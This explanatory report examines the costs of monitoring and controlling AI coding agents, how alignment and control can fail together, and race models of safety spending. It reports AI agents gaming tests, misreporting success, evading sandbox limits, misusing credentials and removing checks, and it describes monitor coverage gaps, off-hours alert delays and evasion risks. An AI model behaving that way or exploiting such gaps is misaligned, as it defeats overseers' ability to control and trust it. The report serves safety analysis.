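# The Control Tax and Organizational Common-Mode Failure in AI Development

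## What are alignment and control, and why does it matter whether they fail together?

Alignment and control are two ways a developer can keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from doing serious harm. Alignment means making the system behave as its developer intends and stay responsive to human oversight. Control means monitoring, restricting and auditing the system so that it cannot do serious harm even if alignment has failed. Control takes money and time and makes the system less useful, and the control tax is the sum of these burdens. A developer that uses both safeguards has a backup, because control may still work if alignment fails. How much that backup helps depends on whether the two safeguards tend to fail together.

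Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also use their own models internally, often as AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

An engineer at an AI company might ask a coding agent to speed up a program that prepares training data. The agent would read the company's code, edit files, run tests and report back an hour later. To do this, it would need much of the access a human programmer has, so it could do much of the damage a dishonest programmer could.

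An agent is misaligned if it acts on aims other than the ones its developer intended. In a fairly mild case, an agent that cannot get a test to pass deletes the test and reports success. In a grave case, it might plant a hidden flaw in the code that later allows it to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer. Most of what monitoring has found is closer to the mild case. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype at Google DeepMind that reviewed a million coding-agent tasks. Most of the events it flagged did not stem from adversarial intent, and often the agent had misread its instructions or been overeager to finish the job. Graver cases raise the worry of loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would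 be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, but misalignment makes it more likely.

### Two safeguards for one coding agent

Alignment work on the coding agent happens mostly in training. The developer rewards honest reports and penalizes deleting tests, then runs evaluations to check whether the agent behaves the same way on new tasks. But good behavior in an evaluation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trying to deceive its developer would behave well there too.

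Control starts from the assumption that what the agent learned in alignment training may not have carried over to its work. The company runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without open internet access, and gives it only the passwords that the task requires. A monitor, a program that is often another AI model, reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and flags what looks wrong. A person or a stronger AI then audits the flagged activity, and perhaps a random sample of the rest, by examining it more closely. Much of the approach comes from computer security, where firms have long planned for employees who work against them. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, made this comparison in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), but noted that agents may act faster and on a larger scale than any rogue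 employee.

Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that a safeguard reaches. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell from a system's reasoning and actions that the system is misbehaving. Even an excellent monitor misses misbehavior in activity it doesn't cover. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward), which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and it widened the coverage after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

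Terminology varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, whether or not anyone suspects it of misalignment. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards. Under the definitions used here, OpenAI's monitoring and security measures both count as control.

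### The control tax and the alignment tax

Each of these measures burdens the developer. The monitor uses computing power, the agent may have to wait while someone looks at a flag, engineers must spend time maintaining the sandbox, and an agent without internet access is less useful. The control tax is all such burdens together. *Control Tax* (Terekhov et al., 2025), a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced the phrase for the operational and financial cost of adding control measures to AI systems.

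Others have since adopted the phrase "control tax." *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) applies it to organizations that use a model they do not own and may lack the logs, technical access or contractual rights that control requires. A frontier developer running its own model on its own systems does not have that problem. If its coding agent goes unmonitored, the company has either not yet built a monitor or decided not to pay for one.

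The term "control tax" echoes the older "alignment tax", sometimes called a safety tax, which is what a developer gives up by making an AI system aligned rather than leaving it unaligned. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that was circulating by January 2023. The aligned model may perform worse at some tasks, the alignment work takes researchers and computing power, and the work delays release. The control tax has similar parts, but it goes toward protection in case the model behaves badly despite alignment work, and it continues for as long as the agent runs, whereas much of the alignment tax comes once, during development.

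Alignment and control also differ in the revenue they bring in. Leike guessed that the alignment work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without this training, so part of the alignment tax paid for itself. Customers seem less likely to pay extra for a monitor that watches a coding agent inside the developer's own offices.

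### Why have both?

Redwood Research's May 2024 essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, by Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, argues for a second safeguard alongside alignment. They were concerned about scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment and deliberately works around its developer's safety measures to gain power. Alignment means trying to ensure that models do not scheme, and control means trying to ensure that a scheming model would not succeed. If a developer does both, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both efforts fail.

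Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought control deserved at least roughly as much investment as alignment, partly because a developer can test it more easily. In a control evaluation, a team of people plays the part of the misaligned model and searches for a way past the safeguards. If a capable team with plenty of time finds none, the model probably won't either. Alignment has no comparable test, because a misaligned model could behave well on purpose. Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed control for the first AIs capable of speeding up safety research, and did not expect it to contain arbitrarily powerful systems. They also did not require the safeguards to hold forever. Catching a model in the act before it does catastrophic harm would count as success, because the developer would then know there was a problem.

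Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Frontier developers have largely accepted the idea. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one matters less. Shah and Flynn compare control to the second set of pedals in a driving instructor's car, which lets the instructor trust the student but still brake. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Shah called alignment "the first line of defense" and said it is always good to have several layers.

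Suppose alignment and control each fail one time in ten, and a thousand companies each use one coding agent. Alignment fails in a hundred of the agents. If control fails in a tenth of those hundred, ten companies have a misaligned agent and nothing to stop it. The second safeguard would then have cut the danger tenfold, from one in ten to one in a hundred. More layers would reduce it further. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) work through an example with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and get a joint failure rate of one in ten billion.

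All of this holds only if the failures are independent. In the example, independence means that the hundred companies with a misaligned agent have monitors and sandboxes just as good as everyone else's. There is no guarantee of that. Whatever spoiled the alignment at those companies may have spoiled the monitoring as well, in which case the control failures will pile up among the same hundred. In the extreme case all of them land there. Control still fails at only a hundred companies in a thousand, exactly as before, but now every one of those companies also has a misaligned agent, and the danger is back to one in ten. Dung and Mai reach the same result for their ten safeguards: if each fails exactly when the others do, the joint rate is one in ten, and nine of the ten have added nothing. (Partial dependence gives a figure in between.)

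Each safeguard has the same failure rate in both versions of the example. A developer that tested its alignment and control separately, and found that each worked nine times in ten, would not know which version applied to it.

### Three ways the failures can be linked

One reason alignment and control may fail together is that a coding agent capable enough to fake good behavior during training may also be capable enough to fool its monitor. Shah and Flynn expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve, because they may come to recognize when they are being watched, or may reason without writing readable text. Google DeepMind's plan therefore ties the required level of detection to a model's measured ability to evade it. Control evaluations partly account for this link, because testers assume from the start that the model is misaligned and trying to get past the safeguards. But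 the testers may be less inventive than the model, or the model may hide its abilities from them. To allow for this, Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggested that if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1 percent, the real figure would more likely be 5 to 20 percent.

Using the same method for both safeguards can also link them. Developers increasingly use AI models to oversee other AI models. Suppose the company has one model score the coding agent's work during training, and later uses a similar model as the monitor. If neither can recognize a certain kind of hidden flaw, training will not discourage it and the monitor will not flag it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies were each right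 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Findings differ on whether buying the monitor from another company would help. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, which suggests it would. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same company. They found much less correlation between a frontier model and a smaller, openly available one, but the smaller models were also much less accurate. Both groups found that shared blind spots are common among AI judges, but neither tested monitors on working agents, so their results don't measure how often such blind spots would defeat both alignment and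 control.

The organization itself is a different kind of link between alignment and control, and it is the subject from here on. Both depend on the same leadership, budget and schedule. Suppose a rival announces a product and the company moves its own launch forward by a month. The alignment team has time for only half of its planned evaluations, and the engineers who were going to extend the monitor to the coding agent's newest tool spend the month on the launch instead. This can go badly even if the agent is not clever, and using entirely separate methods for training and monitoring does not help.

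Dung and Mai come close to this point when they list a low willingness or ability to pay a safety tax among seven conditions that could defeat several alignment techniques at once. They judge that this condition threatens techniques with a high tax but not those with a low one, such as training on human feedback, which companies want anyway because it makes a model more helpful as well as safer. But their analysis leaves out monitoring, so it remains open whether a developer unwilling to pay for thorough alignment would also be unwilling to pay for control. Their point about low-tax techniques also complicates the question, because a company could do plenty of profitable alignment training and still skimp on everything that does not sell.

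OpenAI's announcement of August 2026 shows one company strengthening both safeguards together. Under pressure from an incident, it slowed the scaling of its models, began to demand stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, expanded its monitoring and tightened the isolation of its research systems, all within the same few weeks. This response to an emergency is poor evidence about whether slow neglect would weaken both safeguards together, though it is natural to suspect that it could.

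Engineers call failures of this kind common-cause or common-mode failures. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers cases where a single cause makes several items fail that would otherwise be considered independent. For example, two power supplies plugged into the same socket both stop working if the socket loses power. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) is narrower because the items must also fail in the same manner. Usage has varied, and *On the definition of common-cause failures*, an older technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found no standard definition.

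If the coding agent fakes good behavior in training and later hides its reasoning from the monitor, the failure is common-cause, because one cause has defeated the two safeguards in different ways. If the company underfunds both safeguards, the failure is also common-mode, because alignment and control have failed in the same way, through neglect. A neglectful developer here means one that persistently gives safety work less money, time or authority than the known risks call for. It may still have both safeguards, such as an alignment team whose warnings cannot delay a launch and a monitor that nobody has extended to the newest tools.

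## What do monitoring and auditing cost a developer?

Computing power is the easiest part of the control tax to measure. In August 2026, OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the activity it covered. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than to train it.

OpenAI required the new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It extended the requirement to all inference with tools for Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released. The cost varied substantially across training and evaluation workloads, but OpenAI gave no range.

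The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute OpenAI monitors, but that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors. If that share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5 percent to the company's total inference bill. A developer that halved its coverage would roughly halve its monitoring bill and could still truthfully report an overhead of 20 percent.

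An OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for it. The company therefore bears the cost alone, and it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

### Cheap screening before expensive review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, gives a fuller account of the company's system, which has four automated layers followed by a human response. The system uses little computing power on most activity and a great deal on the small part that looks suspicious.

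Activation probes are the cheapest form of monitoring. They are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard way to build one, in which a developer collects labeled examples and fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the activations in one layer of the model. The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them adds very little cost. The business news outlet NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI designed its probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that meant some false alarms.

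When the probes flag something, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the available transcripts, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. On sensitive workloads, another automated check compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, before the system alerts a person.

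A short formula shows why this arrangement saves money. Let c₀ be the cost of screening a piece of activity, c₁ the cost of reviewing it and c₂ the cost of investigating it, each as a multiple of the compute the agent used to produce it. Let f₁ be the share of all activity that reaches the reviewer, and f₂ the share that reaches the investigator. The monitoring overhead h is then:

h = c₀ + f₁c₁ + f₂c₂

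Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening takes 1 percent of the compute the agent used, review takes 50 percent, and investigation takes 1,000 percent. If 10 percent of activity reaches the reviewer and 0.5 percent reaches the investigator, the overhead is 0.01 + (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.005 × 10) = 0.11, or 11 percent. If all activity goes to the reviewer without screening, and 0.5 percent still reaches the investigator, the overhead is 55 percent.

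| Share reaching the reviewer | Share reaching the investigator | Screening | Review | Investigation | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 100% (no screen) | 0.5% | none | 50% | 5% | 55% |

In this example, sending an extra 0.5 percent of activity to the investigator costs as much as sending an extra 10 percent to the reviewer. A developer can therefore afford false alarms from the probe much more easily than false alarms from the reviewer.

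The 55 percent figure holds only if removing the screen gives the investigator no extra work. With the screen in place, the reviewer sends the investigator one in twenty of the cases it reads. If it did the same while reading everything, 5 percent of all activity would reach the investigator and the overhead would be 100 percent. The real overhead would probably be well below that, because most of what a decent probe clears is harmless.

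Probes can also miss things. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the October post. As a precaution, the company sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity the probes did not flag. In the worked example, this sample would make up nearly half of the reviewer's caseload and account for about 2.4 of the 11 points of overhead. The sample would be the developer's only regular way to find out how much the probes miss, but the developer might be tempted to cut it because most of it would turn out to be harmless.

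At OpenAI, frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, skip the screen and go directly to the reviewer, so monitoring them should add more overhead for the same amount of activity. With the invented numbers, a developer that skipped the screen for a fifth of its monitored activity would have an average overhead of just under 20 percent. This is close only by coincidence to OpenAI's estimate, which is two months older than the description. The example illustrates how overhead can differ fivefold between two workloads at the same company.

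### The people who answer the alerts

Developers can automate much of the review, but a person eventually has to decide what an alert means. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a day, the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 percent of them, and a person needs ten minutes to clear each one. Clearing those 10,000 false alarms would take about 1,667 hours a day, or the work of about 208 full-time reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Because agents also run on weekends, a developer whose reviewers work five days a week would need about 292 of them.

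Reviewers would spend nearly all of that effort on harmless activity. If one task in 100,000 involved real misbehavior and the monitor caught every case, they would find ten real cases a day among 10,010 alarms. Staying attentive is hard with a thousand false alarms for each real one. If the false-alarm rate fell to one in 10,000, about two full-time reviewers could do the work.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that automated stages can get the rate at least that low. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes an earlier version of the company's monitor. By March 2026, it had been running for five months and had analyzed tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 of them raised a moderate-severity alert that called for human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests of the system. At ten minutes each, the alerts would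 have taken about 167 hours to review, or roughly a month of one person's time. A monitor that misses a lot can also produce few alerts, so the figure is better evidence about staffing costs than about safety.

Having someone available at the right time may be a bigger problem than the total number of hours needed. Diario TI reports that false alarms have kept OpenAI from sending round-the-clock alerts for every workload. Only alerts about frontier training reach staff at any hour. Alerts for most other traffic reach people only during working hours, and the company has switched these off for internal Codex traffic. It spends heavily on computing power to review Codex activity but much less on having people ready to respond.

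Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave. If a company instead has someone on duty only from nine to five, Monday to Friday, agents keep working while alerts wait. An alert at six on Friday evening would wait 63 hours, and an alert at a random moment would wait about 15 hours on average.

Someone also has to check the monitoring system itself. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one such audit. An employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and an employee of Redwood Research stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. They had access to the company's code, monitor configurations and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and wrote a 61-page internal report.

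The audit took six person-weeks of outside work, plus the time of the people interviewed, which is little compared with a review staff in the hundreds. Opening its internal systems to outsiders may have been a larger burden for OpenAI. The results also age quickly, because the audit examined the system as it stood on July 21 and did not assess the changes OpenAI was already making. The company would need another audit to learn whether the new version was better.

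OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which replaces some staff time with computing power. According to *How we measure alignment*, these agents get considerable computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. They change a task or its environment, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked the models' progress. The August estimate concerned monitoring, so it presumably excludes these audits.

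### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can check each action before the agent takes it and block any that look dangerous, but the agent then has to wait for every check. If a check takes two seconds and a task involves 500 actions, the checks add about 17 minutes. That makes a one-hour task 28 percent longer, but an eight-hour task only about 3 percent longer. Human approval is much slower. If one action in a hundred needs a person's approval, and each approval takes ten minutes, the 500-action task takes another 50 minutes.

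The alternative is to let the agent keep working and review its work afterwards, which OpenAI calls asynchronous monitoring. NDTV Profit reports that for frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. Training does not have to wait for investigations to finish, so the review uses computing power but adds little delay.

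The drawback is that harm can happen before anyone steps in. On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. The monitor detected this within about 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours had passed, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Most of the delay came after the person began the review. An agent that takes 500 actions an hour would take 125 in 15 minutes and 1,250 in two and a half hours.

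OpenAI has since revised its response procedures. In August, the company expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not conclusively dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. By October, some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically, and the company was working on a safeguard that would pause the workload whenever nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Automatic pauses speed up the response and reduce the need for someone to be awake, but each false alarm that triggers one interrupts real work.

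Blocking everything suspicious has weaknesses even for a developer that can afford it. OpenAI points out in a post about long-running models that many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and ask the user about sensitive ones. Such controls are no longer enough when an agent works by itself for hours, days or weeks, because a harmful course of action may consist of steps that each look innocent.

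If a blocking monitor reread the agent's whole history before every action, then over 500 actions of equal length it would read 125,250 actions' worth of text instead of 500, about 250 times as much. Storing earlier computations would avoid much of this repetition, and a single review at the end of a turn would avoid all of it.

Intervening during training can also make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI has observed that a model may learn to hide misconduct if it earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals the misconduct. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data, giving up what looks like the easiest remedy, penalizing the model on the spot. OpenAI also notes that blocking limits what it can learn about how models would act without the safeguard.

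A developer can reserve blocking for actions that would be hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company or deleting backups, and review the rest later. If only 10 of the 500 actions needed a two-second check, the delay would fall from 17 minutes to 20 seconds. Fixed restrictions add even less overhead, since a network filter doesn't need an AI model, but they limit what the agent can do. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent the kind of access the agent had gained.

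### Lost usefulness and engineering delay

False alarms burden users as well as reviewers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for outside software developers, says the company's monitor can stop a conversation when it identifies a potential issue. It also warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity and that a flag does not show that anyone broke a rule. A customer whose agent stops halfway through a legitimate job loses time and perhaps some of the work.

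Outside customers also take on some of the human review. Unlike the internal system, the external version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This probably lets OpenAI monitor far more activity than its own staff could handle. Customers therefore bear part of the control tax by spending time on review, even if OpenAI does not charge them for the computing power its internal monitoring uses.

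Withholding tools makes an agent less useful even when no alarm goes off. OpenAI restricts network and tool access for its more capable models. A coding agent without open internet access can't look up the latest software documentation or download a component that nobody approved in advance. After the September incident, the company also limited DNS requests, which turn a website's name into a numerical address, to a short list of domains and record types. Someone has to maintain that list, and an agent that needs a domain missing from it will get stuck or need help.

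Sometimes staff lose access to a system altogether. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model it had trained to keep working for long periods. After the model tried to get around the limits of its environment, OpenAI paused access to it, wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under continued monitoring.

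Lost usefulness is harder to price than computing power and could easily cost more. Suppose an agent's work is worth five times the compute it uses. A restriction that reduces the work's value by 4 percent then costs as much as a monitor with a 20 percent overhead, and one that reduces it by 10 percent costs two and a half times as much. A developer that looks only at its computing bill may choose tight restrictions and light monitoring when the opposite would have been cheaper. A developer can also restrict too little and monitor too much, since some tools add little to the work and a lot to the danger.

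Engineering delay is just as hard to convert into money. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company had stopped inference on its research clusters for runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. Some needed further changes, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold when the company published its account. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks during this work.

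Part of this probably came from adding security to systems that researchers were already using. The changes included stronger sandboxes, tighter network isolation and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. A developer that designed its research clusters with isolation from the start might face less disruption, but it would have to do the work before an incident had shown the need.

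OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, which suggests that tighter control was delaying alignment research as well as new products. In the short run, control and alignment research may therefore compete for the same engineers and computing clusters, even at a company that wants to strengthen both.

### Paying for an agent that is easier to monitor

Besides adding ways to watch and restrict a given agent, a developer can choose an agent that is easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared how well a monitor could detect certain properties of a model's behavior from its written reasoning. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match the abilities of a larger model that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute overall.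 OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax.

The overhead formula does not capture the monitorability tax, because it measures the monitor's compute against the agent's. Suppose the small model needs 30 percent more compute than the large one to do the same job, and monitoring adds 11 percent to either. The formula gives an overhead of 11 percent for both models. But compared with running the large model unmonitored, the developer uses 1.11 times the compute with the large model and 1.30 × 1.11, or about 1.44 times, with the small one.

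Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on what else could improve detection. The same researchers found that a weak monitor did better with more compute for its own reasoning, and that the extra compute helped more when the monitor could see the agent's reasoning. If a developer could get the same improvement by spending a further 10 percent on the monitor, it wouldn't need to spend 30 percent more on the agent. But a better monitor can't recover reasoning that the agent never wrote down.

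The monitorability tax would also slow a developer's agents. An agent that writes more before it acts will usually take longer to do the same job, even if the smaller model writes each word faster. This makes the tax more noticeable to engineers and customers than a monitor that runs in the background.

### Will the control tax fall?

Cheaper AI will reduce the monitoring bill for a given amount of work, but it may not reduce the overhead. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on running agents and $20 million on monitoring them, an overhead of 20 percent. If the price of all AI computation falls tenfold, the same work costs $10 million and the monitoring $2 million, so the overhead is still 20 percent. If the developer then runs ten times as many agents, the monitoring bill returns to $20 million.

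The overhead falls only if monitoring gets cheaper relative to running the agent. This could happen if probes became accurate enough to clear more activity, or if a cheap model could reliably monitor an expensive one.

The best evidence that the cost of monitoring can fall a lot comes from Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version added 23.7 percent to inference compute and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system in which light classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to heavier ones. It needed about one-fortieth of the compute of a baseline that applied a heavy classifier to everything, and it refused 0.05 percent of production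 traffic.

The saving came largely from the same kind of staging that OpenAI uses for its agents, but misuse is probably easier to screen for than misalignment. A classifier for chemical weapons looks for a fairly well-defined subject in a conversation. A monitor for misalignment has to judge whether a long series of actions departs from what someone wanted, and the same command may be harmless in one task and a violation in another.

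Weaker monitors also seem to catch less. Diario TI reports that in OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors built on Terra and Luna, two other models in the GPT-5.6 series. Part of the advantage arose because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol, so the comparison may overstate how much the choice of model matters. This also suggests that a developer that switches to a new monitor may have to tune and test the instructions again.

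Extra compute can also help at the cheapest stage. Tillman and Mossing discuss methods that may improve on a simple probe by using more compute, either while the monitor runs or in advance. A developer could use progress of this kind to spend less on the same level of detection, or to get better detection for the same money. If agents become harder to monitor, it may have to forgo the savings just to maintain its current level of detection.

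The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in December 2026 that models are getting harder to monitor. OpenAI has also said that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. In the worked example, a developer might respond to a less readable agent by raising the share of activity sent to the reviewer from 10 to 40 percent and the share sent to the investigator from 0.5 to 1 percent. The overhead would then rise from 11 to 31 percent, regardless of the price of computation.

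The cost of human review, by contrast, depends on the number of alarms and hardly at all on the price of computation. If the million daily tasks became ten million and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, the developer would need 2,083 reviewers on duty each day instead of 208. To keep the staff the same size, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent without missing more real cases. AI investigators can do some of this work, but they are not cheap either, since each case in the worked example takes ten times the agent's compute.

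The computing cost of screening for familiar kinds of misuse seems likely to keep falling. The cost of screening the most capable agents for misalignment seems at least as likely to rise as to fall, because developers need the best detection for the agents that are hardest to understand. Developers also have to pay for some of the testing again with each new model. OpenAI warns that evidence that gave it confidence in one generation may not be sufficient for the next.

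## When does competition make a developer cut these costs?

A developer that weighs only its own interests will pay for control when control costs less than the losses it expects to avoid. Let C be the cost of a safeguard, p₀ the chance of serious harm without it, p₁ the chance with it, L the total loss if the harm occurs, and s the share of that loss that falls on the developer. The developer buys the safeguard if:

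C < (p₀ − p₁) × s × L

Suppose a monitor would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion. A developer that bears 5 percent of the loss would gain only $50 million, so it would not buy the monitor for $200 million. It would have to bear at least 20 percent of the loss for the purchase to be financially worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of mismatch a market failure.

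The share s depends on who is harmed. When a coding agent deletes its developer's own files, the developer bears nearly all of the loss and has good reason to prevent it. When the agent breaks into another company, others bear most of the damage, though the developer may lose customers or face lawsuits. For the largest harms, s must be small because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For example, a company worth $500 billion bears at most 5 percent of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

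The developer also has to guess p₀ and p₁. If it is convinced that its agents are well aligned, it will guess that p₀ is close to zero and may skip control even for harms it would bear in full.

### What a rival adds

All of this can happen without competition, but a rival adds the cost of falling behind. Suppose a cheaper monitor gives the same one-point reduction in risk for $20 million. A developer without rivals would buy it, since it gains $50 million. Now suppose the developer has a rival, and installing the monitor delays a launch by a month, which lowers the developer's chance of winning a $10 billion market by one percentage point. The delay adds an expected loss of $100 million, bringing the monitor's cost to the developer to $120 million. Society loses much less from the delay, because another developer wins the market instead.

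A careless rival also makes precautions less valuable to a developer. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe anyway, the developer's monitor is worth $35 million instead of $50 million.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far this pressure could go when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level k between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus k, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability k and otherwise causes a disaster.

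A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same k, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth k × e, because the AI works with probability k and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The cut therefore gains the team εke/μ. It costs ε/n, because the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

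k = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − k. More teams and more enmity raise it. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety wins fewer races.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases with more information. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take the largest risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 1, in which dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

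| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, no information | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

With μ = 5 and two teams at full enmity, the three figures fall to 0, 5 and 19 percent. The danger therefore depends on how much speed a team can gain by skimping on safety, which nobody has measured for AI, so the model does not show that races are deadly in general. Full enmity is also harsher than the AI business, where a company that comes second can still earn a great deal of money.

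### Paying for safety and performance from one budget

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each company buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning. Safety spending improves the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, but better performance can make those odds worse:

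performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well extra compute translates into safety and performance, respectively. A high θ means more capable systems are much harder to make safe, which Jensen and colleagues describe as a large safety tax. They computed numerically what competing companies would choose and found that, for identical companies, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β.

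Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. A company that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 1), or about 0.71. If those odds were 9 to 1, they fall to about 6.4 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 percent to nearly 14 percent. If θ were 0.5, the same doubling would lower the chance of disaster from 10 percent to about 8.5 percent. So if agents get harder to monitor as they improve, competing developers could spend the savings from cheaper computation on capability and end up less safe.

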